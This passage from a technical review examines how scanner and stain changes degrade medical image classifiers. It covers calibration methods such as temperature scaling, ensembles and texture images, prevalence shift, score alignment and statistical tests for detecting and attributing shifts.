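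The effect on the models' answers looks milder than the hospital comparisons suggest. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* reports that AUC stayed largely stable when slides were rescanned, and that neither model size nor the amount of pretraining data reliably predicted robustness. The largest models' advantage on ImageNet-ES may therefore not extend to pathology.

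However, accuracy can fall sharply while the AUC stays the same. Suppose a classifier calls a patch a tumor when its tumor score exceeds its normal score. On the old scanner, the tumor score minus the normal score is spread evenly from 1 to 3 for tumor patches and from −3 to −1 for normal ones, so every answer is right. A new scanner lowers this difference by 2.8 for every patch. Tumor patches now range from −1.8 to 0.2, so only a tenth of them are still above zero. All normal patches are still classified correctly, so with equal numbers of both, accuracy falls from 100% to 55%. The AUC is still 1 because the shift doesn't change the order of the patches.

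A model with 55.8% accuracy on Camelyon17 could thus still rank images mostly correctly, and a scanner change that leaves AUC stable on rescanned slides could still reduce accuracy at a fixed threshold. The models also differ, since Eastwood and colleagues trained a small network on one hospital's data while the rescanning studies used large pretrained extractors. To find out how much of the hospital gap the scanner causes, someone would need to rescan the same Camelyon17 slides on the other hospitals' machines and report accuracy at the original threshold.

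A laboratory that is about to replace its scanner can rescan a few hundred archived slides with known diagnoses on the new machine and count how many of the model's answers change. This test requires no new labels and would reveal a shifted decision threshold before the first new patient is scanned. It would not reveal the effect of a later change in stain, because the archived slides keep their original stain.

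## What happens to the model's confidence

When a new scanner lowers a classifier's accuracy, the classifier's confidence often stays high and sometimes rises. This makes the drop in accuracy more harmful, because the hospital can't rely on falling confidence scores to show that something has changed or to identify more cases to send to a doctor.

### Why confidence does not follow accuracy

Confidence depends only on the differences between class scores, so it can rise even as the answers get worse. Suppose a classifier's tumor score is 2 above its normal score for half of the source patches and 2 below it for the other half. Its confidence is 0.88 in both groups, and 88% of its answers are right. A new scanner then lowers the tumor score by 4 relative to the normal score for every patch.

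| Gap on old scanner | Gap on new scanner | New answer | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −2 | Normal | 0.88 | 12% |
| −2 | −6 | Normal | 0.998 | 88% |

Accuracy has fallen from 88% to 50%, but average confidence has risen from 0.88 to 0.94. The expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, has gone from 0 to 0.44.

Real shifts are less uniform, but the blood-cell study shows that device differences do affect the scores. Sharma and Tapadiva equalized the mix of cell types across their four datasets and could still tell from the features which dataset a cell came from, with 99.7% accuracy on average. They then removed the three directions in feature space that best separated the datasets and retrained the classifier head. Macro-F1 on the unfamiliar datasets rose by 0.063 on average, with no loss on the source dataset. The original heads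 had evidently relied in part on directions in which the features move when the device changes.

Ordinary training also encourages large gaps between scores. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives the correct class. An image that the network already classifies correctly with a gap of 2 has a loss of 0.127, and widening the gap to 6 reduces the loss to 0.0025. Enlarging the head's weights can widen the gaps, but it also magnifies the effect of any movement in the features.

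### What a user of the scores loses

Measurement shift most directly harms referral rules. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of a system that passes low-confidence images to a physician. Suppose an undetected error costs 20 times as much as a review. If the model's confidence matches its accuracy, it is cheapest to refer every case with a confidence below 0.95, where the chance of error is above 1 in 20. If answers with a confidence of 0.95 are right only 70% of the time on a new scanner, accepting one costs an average of 0.30 × 20 = 6 reviews, instead of the expected 0.05 × 20 = 1.

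A hospital could instead refer a fixed share of cases, starting with those that have the lowest confidence scores. This only requires the scores to rank cases usefully, which they can still do when they are no longer calibrated. In the tumor example, referring the lower-scoring half would catch 88% of the errors. But the hospital could not tell from the scores how many errors remained among the other cases.

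Estimates that average the model's probabilities also fail. In the example, the average tumor probability falls from 50% to 6%, although half of the patches still contain tumors. Anyone who used average confidence to estimate accuracy would expect 94%, but the actual accuracy is 50%.

### Temperature scaling

The standard correction divides every class score *s* by a constant *T*, the temperature, before the softmax:

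$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. Engineers choose the *T* that minimizes the average of −ln *p* on labeled images kept out of training. Dividing every score by the same positive *T* doesn't change which score is largest, so the predictions and accuracy stay the same.

With scores of 2 and 0, confidence is 0.88 at *T* = 1 and 0.73 at *T* = 2. If the classifier is right 88% of the time on source images, *T* = 1 is correct. If accuracy on a new scanner is only 73% and the scores look the same as before, the scanner needs *T* = 2. For two classes and a constant gap *g*, the temperature that matches an accuracy *a* is

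$$T = \frac{g}{\ln\bigl(a/(1-a)\bigr)}$$

A third scanner on which accuracy is 60% would need a temperature of 4.9. The source images and their labels are identical in all three cases, so fitting on them gives *T* = 1 every time. A more flexible correction has the same problem, because the accuracy on the target is still unknown.

One response is to make the source images look more like possible target images. In *Post Hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, Tomani (2021) found that classifiers remained overconfident under shift after the usual corrections, and proposed altering the validation images before fitting the correction. This substantially improved calibration on a range of networks and datasets. In the example, it would work if the alterations happened to reduce accuracy to 73%. Roschewitz and colleagues point out in their 2025 calibration study that the benefit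 depends on how closely the alterations imitate the actual shift.

Another approach uses labeled data from several sources. A single temperature fitted to all of ImageNet-C may not suit any one corruption, so *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) uses the differences between the datasets to adjust the temperature. Roschewitz and colleagues consider it highly impractical to require several labeled datasets that also cover future shifts. The requirement may be more practical for a hospital group that already has labeled images from six scanners, though a seventh scanner could still fall outside their range.

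### Calibration on corrupted photographs

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on 16 corruptions at five severities. Both accuracy and calibration worsened as severity increased. Temperature scaling worked well on unaltered and mildly corrupted images, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose significantly as the corruptions became stronger. It was still better than no correction on these photographs, but it made the probabilities worse on a dataset of online advertisements with artificially scrambled features.

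Ensembles did best. Ovadia and colleagues trained ten copies of a network from different random starting points and averaged their probabilities. Five copies gave most of the benefit, and a single network with twice as many filters did not match the ensemble under medium or strong corruption. Ensembles help because their members tend to make different mistakes. If three members each give a tumor probability of 0.9 and a new scanner pushes one of them to 0.1, the average falls from 0.9 to 0.63. A single network has no other members' predictions to average with its own. Averaging doesn't help when the scanner causes every member to make the same mistake.

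Minderer and colleagues compared 180 models from 16 families to see whether newer architectures had solved the problem. These included vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and MLP-Mixer, neither of which uses the convolutions of a residual network. Calibration still worsened with corruption on ImageNet-C, but more slowly for these two families, with or without temperature scaling. Larger models tended to be slightly worse calibrated on unaltered photographs but better calibrated on strongly corrupted ones.

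Ovadia and colleagues found that good calibration on source data usually does not carry over to shifted data, while Minderer and colleagues found that the best-calibrated models on ImageNet were also among the best-calibrated on several shifted datasets. These findings seem to conflict, but Ovadia and colleagues mainly compared ways of correcting or averaging the same kind of network, and Minderer and colleagues compared different architectures. A better architecture may change how features respond to corruption, which temperature scaling cannot do.

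Minderer and colleagues also argued that accuracy usually matters more than calibration when a system can abstain. They compared two models, one with an error rate 8 percentage points lower and the other with an ECE 0.009 lower. The more accurate model did better at every error penalty tested, as long as the system abstained on no more than 70% of images. This is a convincing reason not to choose a model for a tiny difference in ECE, but it does not apply to the much larger calibration errors that a change of device can cause.

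Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three newer designs, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident rather than overconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older vision transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher ECE (0.094 against 0.038). Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the older model. Without temperature scaling, the newer models became better calibrated as the corruptions in ImageNet-C became more severe.

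This improvement can occur even if a model's confidence does not track the damage. Suppose a model is right 86% of the time and has an average confidence of 77%. If corruption reduces its accuracy to 77% and its confidence stays the same, accuracy and confidence match by coincidence. Temperature scaling on the source data would have raised its confidence to 86%, leaving it 9 points overconfident on the corrupted images. Hekler and colleagues found such harm with EVA, where temperature scaling raised ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two highest severities.

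The newer models lost this protection when Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned them on about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions. Calibration again worsened with corruption for every architecture, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. A hospital therefore can't assume that a general model's behavior on ImageNet-C will carry over after fine-tuning.

### Eight tasks with real shifts

Roschewitz and colleagues tested calibration on naturally occurring shifts. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, using five losses, and compared ten corrections applied after training. Of the models, 240 were networks of six types trained from scratch, and 180 were fine-tuned foundation models, including DINOv2 and CLIP.

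Besides plain cross-entropy, the losses included three that discourage extreme confidence:

- Label smoothing softens the correct answers. With two classes and the setting used in the study, the labels 1 and 0 become 0.975 and 0.025, so the loss is lowest at a score gap of 3.7 and no longer rewards ever larger gaps.
- Entropy regularization rewards the network for spreading probability over the classes.
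- Focal loss gives less weight to images that the network already classifies with high confidence.

A loss combining label smoothing with entropy regularization gave the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) under shift on seven of the eight tasks, for networks trained from scratch and not corrected afterward. When a correction was applied after training, no loss was consistently better than plain cross-entropy.

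Two of the tasks come closest to a pure measurement shift. In the first, models sorted mammograms from the EMBED collection into four classes of breast density. They were trained on ordinary images from one machine, the Selenia Dimensions, and tested on images from five other machines and on another type of image from the Selenia Dimensions. The second task is Camelyon17, with the three training hospitals used in *WILDS*. The study lists it as a change of staining, but the scanners differ too.

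The table gives approximate ranges of ECE on the shifted images, read from the study's charts. Each range covers different combinations of loss and correction, averaged over the networks. On every task except Camelyon17, a few combinations fall above the range.

| Task | What changes | Trained from scratch | Fine-tuned foundation models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBED | Scanner | 0.04–0.09 | 0.02–0.08 |
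| Camelyon17 | Stain and scanner | 0.03–0.08 | 0.02–0.10 |
| Chest X-rays | Scanner, patients, disease frequency | 0.06–0.14 | 0.02–0.12 |
| Retina photographs | Camera, patients, disease frequency | 0.08–0.18 | 0.04–0.14 |
| Living17 | Kinds of animal within each class | 0.15–0.35 | 0.04–0.14 |
| Entity30 | Kinds of object within each class | 0.05–0.30 | 0.05–0.18 |
| iCam | Places where wildlife cameras stand | 0.05–0.25 | 0.04–0.16 |
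| DomainNet | Photographs to drawings and paintings | 0.10–0.40 | 0.10–0.40 |

The two device-related tasks have some of the lowest calibration errors, but this does not show that device changes are harmless. If a model is calibrated on the source data and its confidence stays the same on the target data, its overconfidence there equals the accuracy it has lost. A low ECE may therefore reflect a mild shift. Training on data from three hospitals probably also helped keep the ECE low on Camelyon17.

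The ECE also doesn't capture all of the decline on Camelyon17, because it doesn't get worse when a model becomes less accurate but remains calibrated. The Brier score, which averages the squared differences between the probabilities and the correct answers, does. For networks trained from scratch, it rose from 0.01–0.02 on the source hospitals to 0.135–0.17 on the new ones.

Roschewitz and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned foundation models are better calibrated under shift, and attribute this to pretraining rather than model size. The charts suggest the benefit is largest for population shifts, such as the one in Living17. On Camelyon17 the ECE ranges overlap almost completely, although the Brier score improved to between 0.09 and 0.15. Pretraining on varied images may help more with unfamiliar subpopulations, such as new dog breeds, than with unfamiliar tissue stains.

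### Calibrating with unrelated images

The best correction for single models was also one of the simplest. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, such as fabric or bark, to the labeled source images used to fit the temperature. The textures belonged to none of the classes, so each was given a label that divided the probability equally among all the classes. The texture set was about a tenth the size of the source set.

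In the earlier example, 88 of 100 source images with a score gap of 2 are classified correctly, so *T* is 1. Adding ten textures with the same gap, each labeled half tumor and half normal, lowers the best confidence for the whole collection to (88 + 5)/110, or about 0.85, which requires a temperature of 1.18. This reduces overconfidence from 15 points to 12 on a scanner with 73% accuracy, but makes the classifier underconfident by 3 points on source images.

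The textures contain no information about the new scanner and simply make the model less confident on all images. This fits the study's finding that the textures helped on medical images, which look nothing like them. It also fits the results on five of the eight tasks, including Camelyon17, where the improvement under shift came with worse calibration on the source. A hospital that keeps its old scanner would therefore get worse calibration in exchange for protection it does not need.

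Two more elaborate methods choose a separate temperature for each image. Energy-based calibration uses a quantity that the softmax discards, the overall level of the scores:

$$E = -\ln \sum_k e^{s_k}$$

Scores of 2 and 0 give the same confidence as scores of 5 and 3, but the first pair has an energy of −2.1 and the second has an energy of −5.1. The energy-based method fits one bell curve to the energies of correctly classified source images and another to those of errors and unrelated images. It lowers the temperature for images whose energy is typical of correct classifications and raises it for those whose energy is typical of the other group. Density-aware calibration adjusts the temperature based on how far an image's features are from those of its nearest neighbors in the source data, measured at several layers of the network. It can be combined with other corrections.

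Energy-based calibration had achieved the best published results on corrupted CIFAR and ImageNet photographs, particularly when combined with the density-aware method. On the eight real shifts, plain temperature scaling with textures did at least as well. Energy-based calibration uses unrelated images, which its earlier competitors did not. When Roschewitz and colleagues gave every method the same images, they found no significant difference between the methods, so much of energy-based calibration's earlier lead may have come from those images.

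Density-aware calibration substantially improved calibration on EMBED, worsened it for some combinations on Camelyon17, and had little effect on three other tasks. Strong blur or noise may push features far from any source features, where distance is informative. A new stain can instead move a tumor patch into the region that normal patches used to occupy. The patch then has close neighbors and ordinary energy, which give neither method a basis for lowering the model's confidence.

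### Calibrate an ensemble before averaging

Outside the corruption benchmarks, Roschewitz and colleagues combined random groups of three models and found that the ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their individual members, whichever correction they used. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models gave the best overall results. In the charts for these ensembles and their members, ECE runs from about 0.015 to 0.045 on Camelyon17 and from 0.03 to 0.065 on EMBED. The corresponding ranges for networks trained from scratch are 0.03 to 0.08 on Camelyon17 and 0.05 to 0.09 on EMBED.

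Fitting a temperature for each ensemble member and then averaging gave lower errors on shifted images, but averaging first and then fitting one temperature was better on the source for most tasks. This is probably because calibrated members disagree on some source images, which makes their average slightly underconfident. Fitting a temperature after averaging removes this underconfidence, which would otherwise have offset some of the overconfidence on a new device.

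Textures often made ensembles worse, both on source data and under shift, including on EMBED and Camelyon17. Averaging the members' predictions already lowers confidence, and the textures lower it further. A developer who uses an ensemble should therefore calibrate its members only on ordinary source images.

### Blood cells: confident and wrong

The calibration failure was far larger for the blood-cell classifiers, which Sharma and Tapadiva trained on one dataset and applied to three recorded elsewhere. Mean ECE across 15 feature extractors rose from 0.004 on the source dataset to 0.35 on the three targets. Using bins with equal numbers of predictions gave the same target figure, so the choice of bins does not explain the increase. Calibration was worst on Raabin, the smartphone dataset, for 13 of the 15 extractors, and ECE there ranged from 0.31 to 0.63 across extractors.

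Fitting a temperature on source labels reduced the average expected calibration error (ECE) only to 0.32, because the classifiers were already almost perfectly calibrated on the source and the fitted temperature was close to 1. Fitting it on target labels reduced the ECE to 0.07. This is a best case to aim for, since it uses the labels of the whole target set.

On the targets, the classifiers' uncorrected probabilities had an average −ln *p* of 3.20, where *p* is the probability given to the correct cell type and a lower score is better. The source-fitted temperature reduced the score to 2.52. Both scores are worse than the 1.61 (ln 5) that comes from giving each of the five types a probability of 20%, so by this measure a doctor would have been better off without the classifiers' probabilities. The target-fitted temperature brought the score down to 1.21, so the classifiers' probabilities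 were useful once their confidence was reduced enough.

As with the loss of accuracy, the device may not be the only cause of the loss of confidence. The contrast with EMBED and Camelyon17 is also not a fair comparison of tasks, because the blood-cell heads learned from a single dataset on which they made almost no errors, so their confidence had a lot of room to fall.

### What a few labels per device would buy

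Sharma and Tapadiva also fitted the temperature on small samples of labeled target images and tested it on the rest.

| Labeled target images | ECE on the target |
|---|---|
| None, uncorrected | 0.351 |
| 4 | 0.165 |
| 8 | 0.124 |
| 16 | 0.100 |
| 32 | 0.088 |
| 64 | 0.081 |
| All | 0.074 |

On average, four labels removed about half of the error, and 32 came close to the result with all labels. So few are enough because only one number has to be fitted and the original confidence was far too high. Labeling 32 cells would take many laboratories less time than installing the scanner. A single hospital with only four labels, however, could draw an unlucky sample.

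The same 32 labels would give a much less precise estimate of accuracy. If the classifier is right on 60% of target images, the accuracy measured on 32 of them will typically be off by about 9 points, and an error of 17 points would not be surprising. Estimating accuracy to within 5 points would take about 370 labels.

The sample also needs to match the cases the laboratory will see. In the typical blood mix that Sharma and Tapadiva use for another test, 62% of white cells are neutrophils and 1% are basophils, so most samples of 32 would contain no basophils. The single temperature fitted to such a sample would mainly reflect the common types. A temperature also would not correct the classifier that labelled most lymphocytes on MLL23 as neutrophils. It would only lower the classifier's confidence in all its answers, right or wrong.

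Adding a constant to the scores can correct errors that a temperature cannot. In the tumor example at the start of this section, the new scanner lowered every gap by 4, and adding 4 back restores both the original accuracy and the original calibration. No temperature changes the classifier's answers, and even a very large one would only lower its confidence to 0.5, matching its accuracy of 50%. With two classes, adding a constant means fitting one constant and a temperature instead of a temperature alone. With five cell types, it means fitting four constants and a temperature, which requires more labels and examples of every type.

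If the hospital is only replacing a scanner, the archived slides it rescans as a test can also supply these labels. The hospital should fit the correction on some patients' slides and check it on other patients' slides, because patches from one slide are too similar for a fair test. A new stain or any software update that changes the images would require a new sample.

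## Detecting the shift and identifying its cause

When a classifier is used with a new scanner and no labels are available, the first sign of a shift is usually a change in the classifier's outputs, such as a jump in the number of images it flags as diseased. A real rise in disease causes the same jump but requires a different correction.

*International Multi-Centre Validation of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports an extreme case. A network trained on scans from one device to separate normal from abnormal retinal development flagged 95% of the normal scans from another device as abnormal. Its F1 score was still 0.86, but a program that flagged every scan would score the same if three quarters of them were abnormal. A clinic that saw only the network's outputs might have mistaken the effect of the new device for a rise in eye disease.

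The following invented case has the same ambiguity. A classifier normally flags 26% of tissue patches as tumor, and one month it flags 50%.

| | Patches with tumor | Tumor patches flagged | Normal patches flagged | All patches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 90% | 10% | 26% |
| If cancer is more common | 50% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| If the scanner is new | 20% | 98% | 38% | 50% |

If cancer has become more common, the tumor scores should go up, because an ambiguous patch is now more likely to be a tumor. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) describes a correction that refits the probabilities on the old labeled images, using a temperature and an added constant for each class. The refit weights each class by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one. If the classifier was well calibrated before and tumors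 go from 20% to 50% of patches, this amounts to adding ln 4, or about 1.4, to the gap between the tumor and normal scores. On 30 medical tasks with altered class frequencies, the correction kept calibration error close to zero, while temperature scaling alone did not. On the 24 tasks with only two classes, it also reduced classification errors by a quarter on average.

If the scanner is the cause, the tumor scores are already too high and need to come down. Raising them by another 1.4 would produce more false alarms.

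### Aligning the scores

The opposite mistake is to treat a real change in disease as a scanner effect. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, propose a simple remedy for new scanners that carries this risk. They call it unsupervised prediction alignment. It needs the classifier's scores on a set of source images, called the reference set, and on some unlabeled images from the new scanner. If *F* is the share of images with a score of at most *s*, the corrected score is

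$$s' = F_{\text{ref}}^{-1}\bigl(F_{\text{new}}(s)\bigr)$$

Suppose a score of 0.6 exceeds 97% of the scores on the new scanner, and a score of 0.4 exceeds 97% of the scores in the reference set. The method replaces 0.6 with 0.4. It computes the two cumulative distributions, joins points on them with straight lines, and uses the resulting curve to convert every later score. The order of the images stays the same, so the AUC doesn't change.

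In breast screening, alignment worked well where the scores had shifted a lot. The classifier's threshold was set on Hologic scanners in the UK. On IMS Giotto scanners in Hungary, alignment raised Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) from 0.295 to 0.651. On Siemens and GE scanners, it restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity but hardly changed the index (0.599 to 0.594 on Siemens, 0.644 to 0.640 on GE). About 250 exams from a new scanner were enough for alignment. Sites with several scanners need a separate alignment for each, so that a software update on one doesn't affect the others.

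Roschewitz and colleagues state that the method assumes disease is about as common in the new images as in the reference set. Errors in this assumption matter less in screening. Only about 2% of the mammograms showed cancer, so even if that proportion doubled, the share of flagged images would change by little more than a percentage point, and alignment would remove only that small change.

If half of the patches in the tissue example really contain tumors, alignment would still bring the share of flagged patches back from 50% to 26%, leaving at least 24 of every 50 tumor patches unflagged.

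*Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* measures this harm on real cells. It tests small classifiers, which learned from a large network to recognize dividing cells, on a scanner not used in training. At natural prevalence, dividing cells made up 35% to 43% of the cells, about the same share as on the training scanners. The researchers then removed randomly chosen cells to bring the share to 20% or 60%. The table gives F1 scores.

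| Dividing cells | ResNet-18, uncorrected | ResNet-18, aligned | ConvNeXt-T, uncorrected | ConvNeXt-T, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural share | 0.725 | 0.760 | 0.765 | 0.781 |
| 20% | 0.609 | 0.566 | 0.661 | 0.597 |
| 60% | 0.784 | 0.771 | 0.815 | 0.783 |

Alignment helped both networks when the share of dividing cells had stayed roughly the same, and made both worse when it had changed. F1 falls when dividing cells become rarer, even without alignment, so the effect of alignment can only be judged within each row. If alignment makes a network flag 40% of cells when only 20% are dividing, at least half of the flagged cells are not dividing, and F1 cannot exceed 0.67 even if the network finds every dividing cell.

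### Testing outputs and features

Before choosing a correction, a hospital can test whether its new images differ from the reference set. In their 2024 study of shift identification, Roschewitz and colleagues compared tests on the classifier's outputs with tests on image features.

The output test takes the probabilities that the classifier gives to one class and applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

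$$D = \max_t \bigl|F_{\text{ref}}(t) - F_{\text{new}}(t)\bigr|$$

If the model assigns a tumor probability below 0.2 to 70% of the reference images and 55% of the new ones, and no other cut-off gives a larger gap, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic *D* is 0.15. The test computes a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets came from the same distribution. With 2,000 reference images and 500 new ones, chance produces a *D* above about 0.07 only 5% of the time. With 100 new images, this 5% threshold rises to about 0.14, so the test can detect only large shifts in small batches.

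A classifier with four classes needs four such tests, and each could raise a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction keeps the overall false-alarm rate within a chosen limit by dividing that limit by the number of tests. For a limit of 5%, a result is significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/4, or 0.0125.

The feature test compares vectors of features instead of probabilities. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which rests on a measure of similarity between two feature vectors:

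$$\kappa(z, z') = e^{-\lVert z-z'\rVert^2/(2\sigma)}$$

The similarity is 1 for identical vectors and falls toward 0 as the distance between them grows, with σ controlling how quickly it falls. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the reference set, plus the average within the new set, minus twice the average between the sets. If the average similarity is 0.6 within each set and 0.5 between them, the squared MMD is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. It should be near zero when both sets come from the same distribution.

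A permutation test checks whether the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two sets of images is larger than chance would explain. A program pools the images, randomly divides them into two groups of the original sizes, and recomputes the MMD, repeating this many times. If 10 of 1,000 random divisions give a value at least as large as the real one, the p-value is about 0.01. The program must keep images from the same exam in the same group. Otherwise, similarities among one patient's images would look like a difference between the sets and cause false alarms.

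With 250 mammography exams, the output test detected 25% of the simulated scanner shifts. Feature tests detected at least 80%, except when the feature extractor had random weights. When the share of women in chest X-ray data changed, the output test raised an alarm less than 5% of the time, about as often as by chance. The output test did better than feature tests on changes in class frequency, where feature tests detected fewer than half of the changes on average, even with 1,000 images.

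These results follow from what each test measures. A change in how many patients are sick shifts many of the predicted probabilities from one end of the scale to the other, but changes only some of the features. A new scanner may shift the features in a direction that does not affect the class scores, so the feature test can raise an alarm even when accuracy has not fallen. The output test can also miss a drop in accuracy. If a scanner pushes the scores of some tumors below the threshold and those of an equal number of normal patches above it, accuracy falls, but the distribution of probabilities may look almost the same.

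The choice of extractor mattered a good deal. The best extractors were trained on unlabeled images, and one trained only on everyday photographs was sometimes better than one trained on the relevant kind of medical image. The classifier's own extractor was worse at detecting subtle shifts, probably because its training favors features that matter for the diagnosis. This preference may also explain why an earlier comparison on retinal photographs, which Roschewitz and colleagues cite, found MMD less sensitive than output tests.

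Running both kinds of test and correcting for the total number of tests gave the best results overall. With 1,000 images, the combination detected nearly every type of shift more than 80% of the time, and the false alarm rate stayed around 5% on most datasets. At that rate, a hospital that tests every week would still get two or three false alarms a year.

### From detection to cause

Roschewitz and colleagues use the different strengths of the two tests to work out what has changed. Their procedure needs a labeled reference set but no labels for the new images:

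1. Run the output and feature tests. If neither finds a significant difference, stop.
2. Estimate how common each class is in the new images.
3. Resample the reference set so that its classes have these estimated frequencies.
4. Repeat the feature test. If the difference has disappeared, attribute the shift to class frequencies alone.
5. If the features still differ, the images themselves have changed. Repeat the output test. If the outputs differed before the resampling and no longer do, conclude that class frequencies changed as well. Otherwise, attribute the shift to the images alone.

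The second step is the least obvious. Let *w* for each class *k* be the ratio of its new frequency to its reference frequency, and let *p* be the classifier's probabilities. The method looks for the ratios at which, for every class *i*,

$$P_{\text{ref}}(i) = \text{average over new images of}\;\; \frac{p_i(x)}{\sum_k w_k\,p_k(x)}$$

(The study prints the definition of *w* inverted, but its later equations require the form used here.) The division gives less weight to images that have become more common, so that the new collection resembles the reference set again.

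For example, suppose a calibrated classifier gives every patch a tumor probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, and half of the reference patches contain tumor. In a new batch, 26% of the patches get 0.9 and the rest get 0.1. The ratios that satisfy the equation are 0.4 for tumor and 1.6 for normal, so the estimated tumor share is 0.4 × 50% = 20%. Averaging the probabilities would give 31%, because the probabilities still reflect the tumor frequency in the reference patches.

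To test the whole procedure, the researchers drew samples with known shifts from collections of chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, 200 times for each setting. The procedure correctly identified 85% of pure frequency shifts with 500 images and 95% with 1,000. For scanner and camera shifts alone, it averaged 89% with 500 images, or 250 exams for mammograms.

Mixed shifts, in which both equipment and class frequency change, were harder to identify. With 1,000 images, the procedure recognized them every time on the retinal photographs, but only 79% of the time on mammograms and 77% on one set of chest X-rays. For a hospital that adopts a classifier built elsewhere, this is the most important weakness, because both its machines and its patients are likely to differ from those in the training data.

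The procedure also cannot distinguish a new scanner from a change in the patients, such as a different share of women, because it classifies both as a change in the images. The equipment records that Castro and colleagues recommend collecting would help more here than another statistical test. If the records show that a scanner was replaced the day before a shift began, a manager has good reason to suspect the replacement.

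The shifts tested may also have been easier to handle than some real ones. For the mammograms and chest X-rays, the researchers simulated a scanner shift by changing the mix of scanners already in the collection. A scanner unlike any of these could distort the outputs more, which would affect the estimate that the later steps depend on.

### When the scanner distorts the estimate

The equation in the second step holds only if the images within each class look the same as before. A new scanner breaks this condition. In the tissue example, the classifier flagged 50% of patches after the scanner changed. Anyone who assumed that it still flagged 90% of tumors and 10% of normal patches would calculate a tumor share of

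$$\frac{0.50 - 0.10}{0.90 - 0.10} = 0.5$$

The true share was still 0.2. This calculation is the two-class form of a standard method called black-box shift estimation (BBSE). Another method, expectation maximization (EM), uses the old class frequencies as its first guess. It adjusts the predicted probabilities to fit that guess, averages them to get a new guess, and repeats until the guess settles.

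*Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* tested both methods with the ResNet-18 on each unfamiliar scanner.

| Scanner | True share of dividing cells | Share the classifier flagged | EM estimate | BBSE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aperio CS2 | 43% | 43% | 58% | 41% |
| Hamamatsu S360 | 35% | 21% | 9% | 8% |
| Hamamatsu XR | 38% | 58% | 66% | 61% |

On the two Hamamatsu scanners, both methods increased the error. The S360 lowered the scores, so the classifier flagged too few cells and the methods underestimated the proportion of dividing cells. A version of EM with an extra calibration step estimated it at 4%. Correcting the classifier with these estimates reduced its average F1 from 0.725 to between 0.52 and 0.55.

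Roschewitz and colleagues use a different estimator, which the mitosis experiments did not include, but it relies on the same assumption, so there is no reason to expect it to avoid the same error. If a scanner lowers all scores, their procedure can estimate too few positives. The resampled reference set then has low scores too, so the outputs match and the procedure reports a mixed shift although only the scanner has changed. A hospital should therefore not use the estimated class frequencies to correct its classifier unless the features also match after resampling.

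Information from outside the classifier can distinguish between the possible causes of a shift. Screening programs usually have a rough estimate of how common the disease is, and Roschewitz and colleagues suggest resampling the reference set to match that prevalence before aligning scores. They also suggest waiting a few days between detecting a shift and correcting it, so that a person can look for other causes.

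A second, more robust classifier can also supply the missing information. In the mitosis experiments, the researchers ran the large teacher network on a few unlabeled images from the new scanner and added one constant to the small network's scores, chosen to make the two networks agree as closely as possible. For the ResNet-18, this raised F1 to 0.762 at the natural share of dividing cells, 0.646 at 20% and 0.832 at 60%. Five images, with about 150 cells, worked nearly as well as the full set. But the teacher's mistakes carry over, and with a teacher that flagged too many cells, the gain at the natural share was only 0.004.

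### Checking images one at a time

The tests described so far need a batch of images, and a batch can shift even if no single image looks odd. Dombrowski and colleagues distinguish this drift from outliers, which can appear when nothing has changed overall. Drift requires a decision about the model, such as whether to retrain it or stop using it, while an outlier requires a decision about one image, often before the next patient is seen or, in a moving car, within a second.

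Many methods score each image by how closely it resembles the classifier's training data. The oldest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the classifier's confidence in its predicted class. ODIN refines it by raising the softmax temperature and slightly perturbing the input. Later methods use the features inside the network. ReAct clips unusually large values, ASH discards all but the largest values, and ViM measures how far the features lie from the directions common in the source data.

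Baek and colleagues compared the five methods on ImageNet-ES, their dataset of photographs of a screen taken at many camera settings, with EfficientNet-B0 as the classifier. Developers had mostly designed such methods to reject images of unknown classes. That goal makes little sense for an overexposed photograph of a known object, so Baek and colleagues used a more practical criterion. They judged each method by how well it accepted images that the classifier got right and rejected those it got wrong.

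The older methods, MSP and ODIN, came closer to this goal. Their average scores rose fairly steadily with accuracy across the 54 combinations of lighting and manual camera settings. The relationship was weaker for the three newer methods, ViM, ReAct and ASH. At the worst settings, ViM's scores rose as accuracy fell, and it accepted many images that the classifier got wrong. ReAct still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as the older methods, while ViM and ASH did worst. ViM did best of the five on images of unknown classes.

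A possible reason for ViM's failure is that a nearly black picture produces few strong features, so little of its feature vector points in an unusual direction. Confidence drops for the same picture because nothing in it favors one class over another.

Confidence is still not a safe check for a new scanner, since the blood-cell classifiers made wrong predictions with high confidence. The comparison supports using MSP as a low-compute baseline for detecting bad exposures, and distrusting newer methods validated only on unknown classes.

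### Refusing bad images

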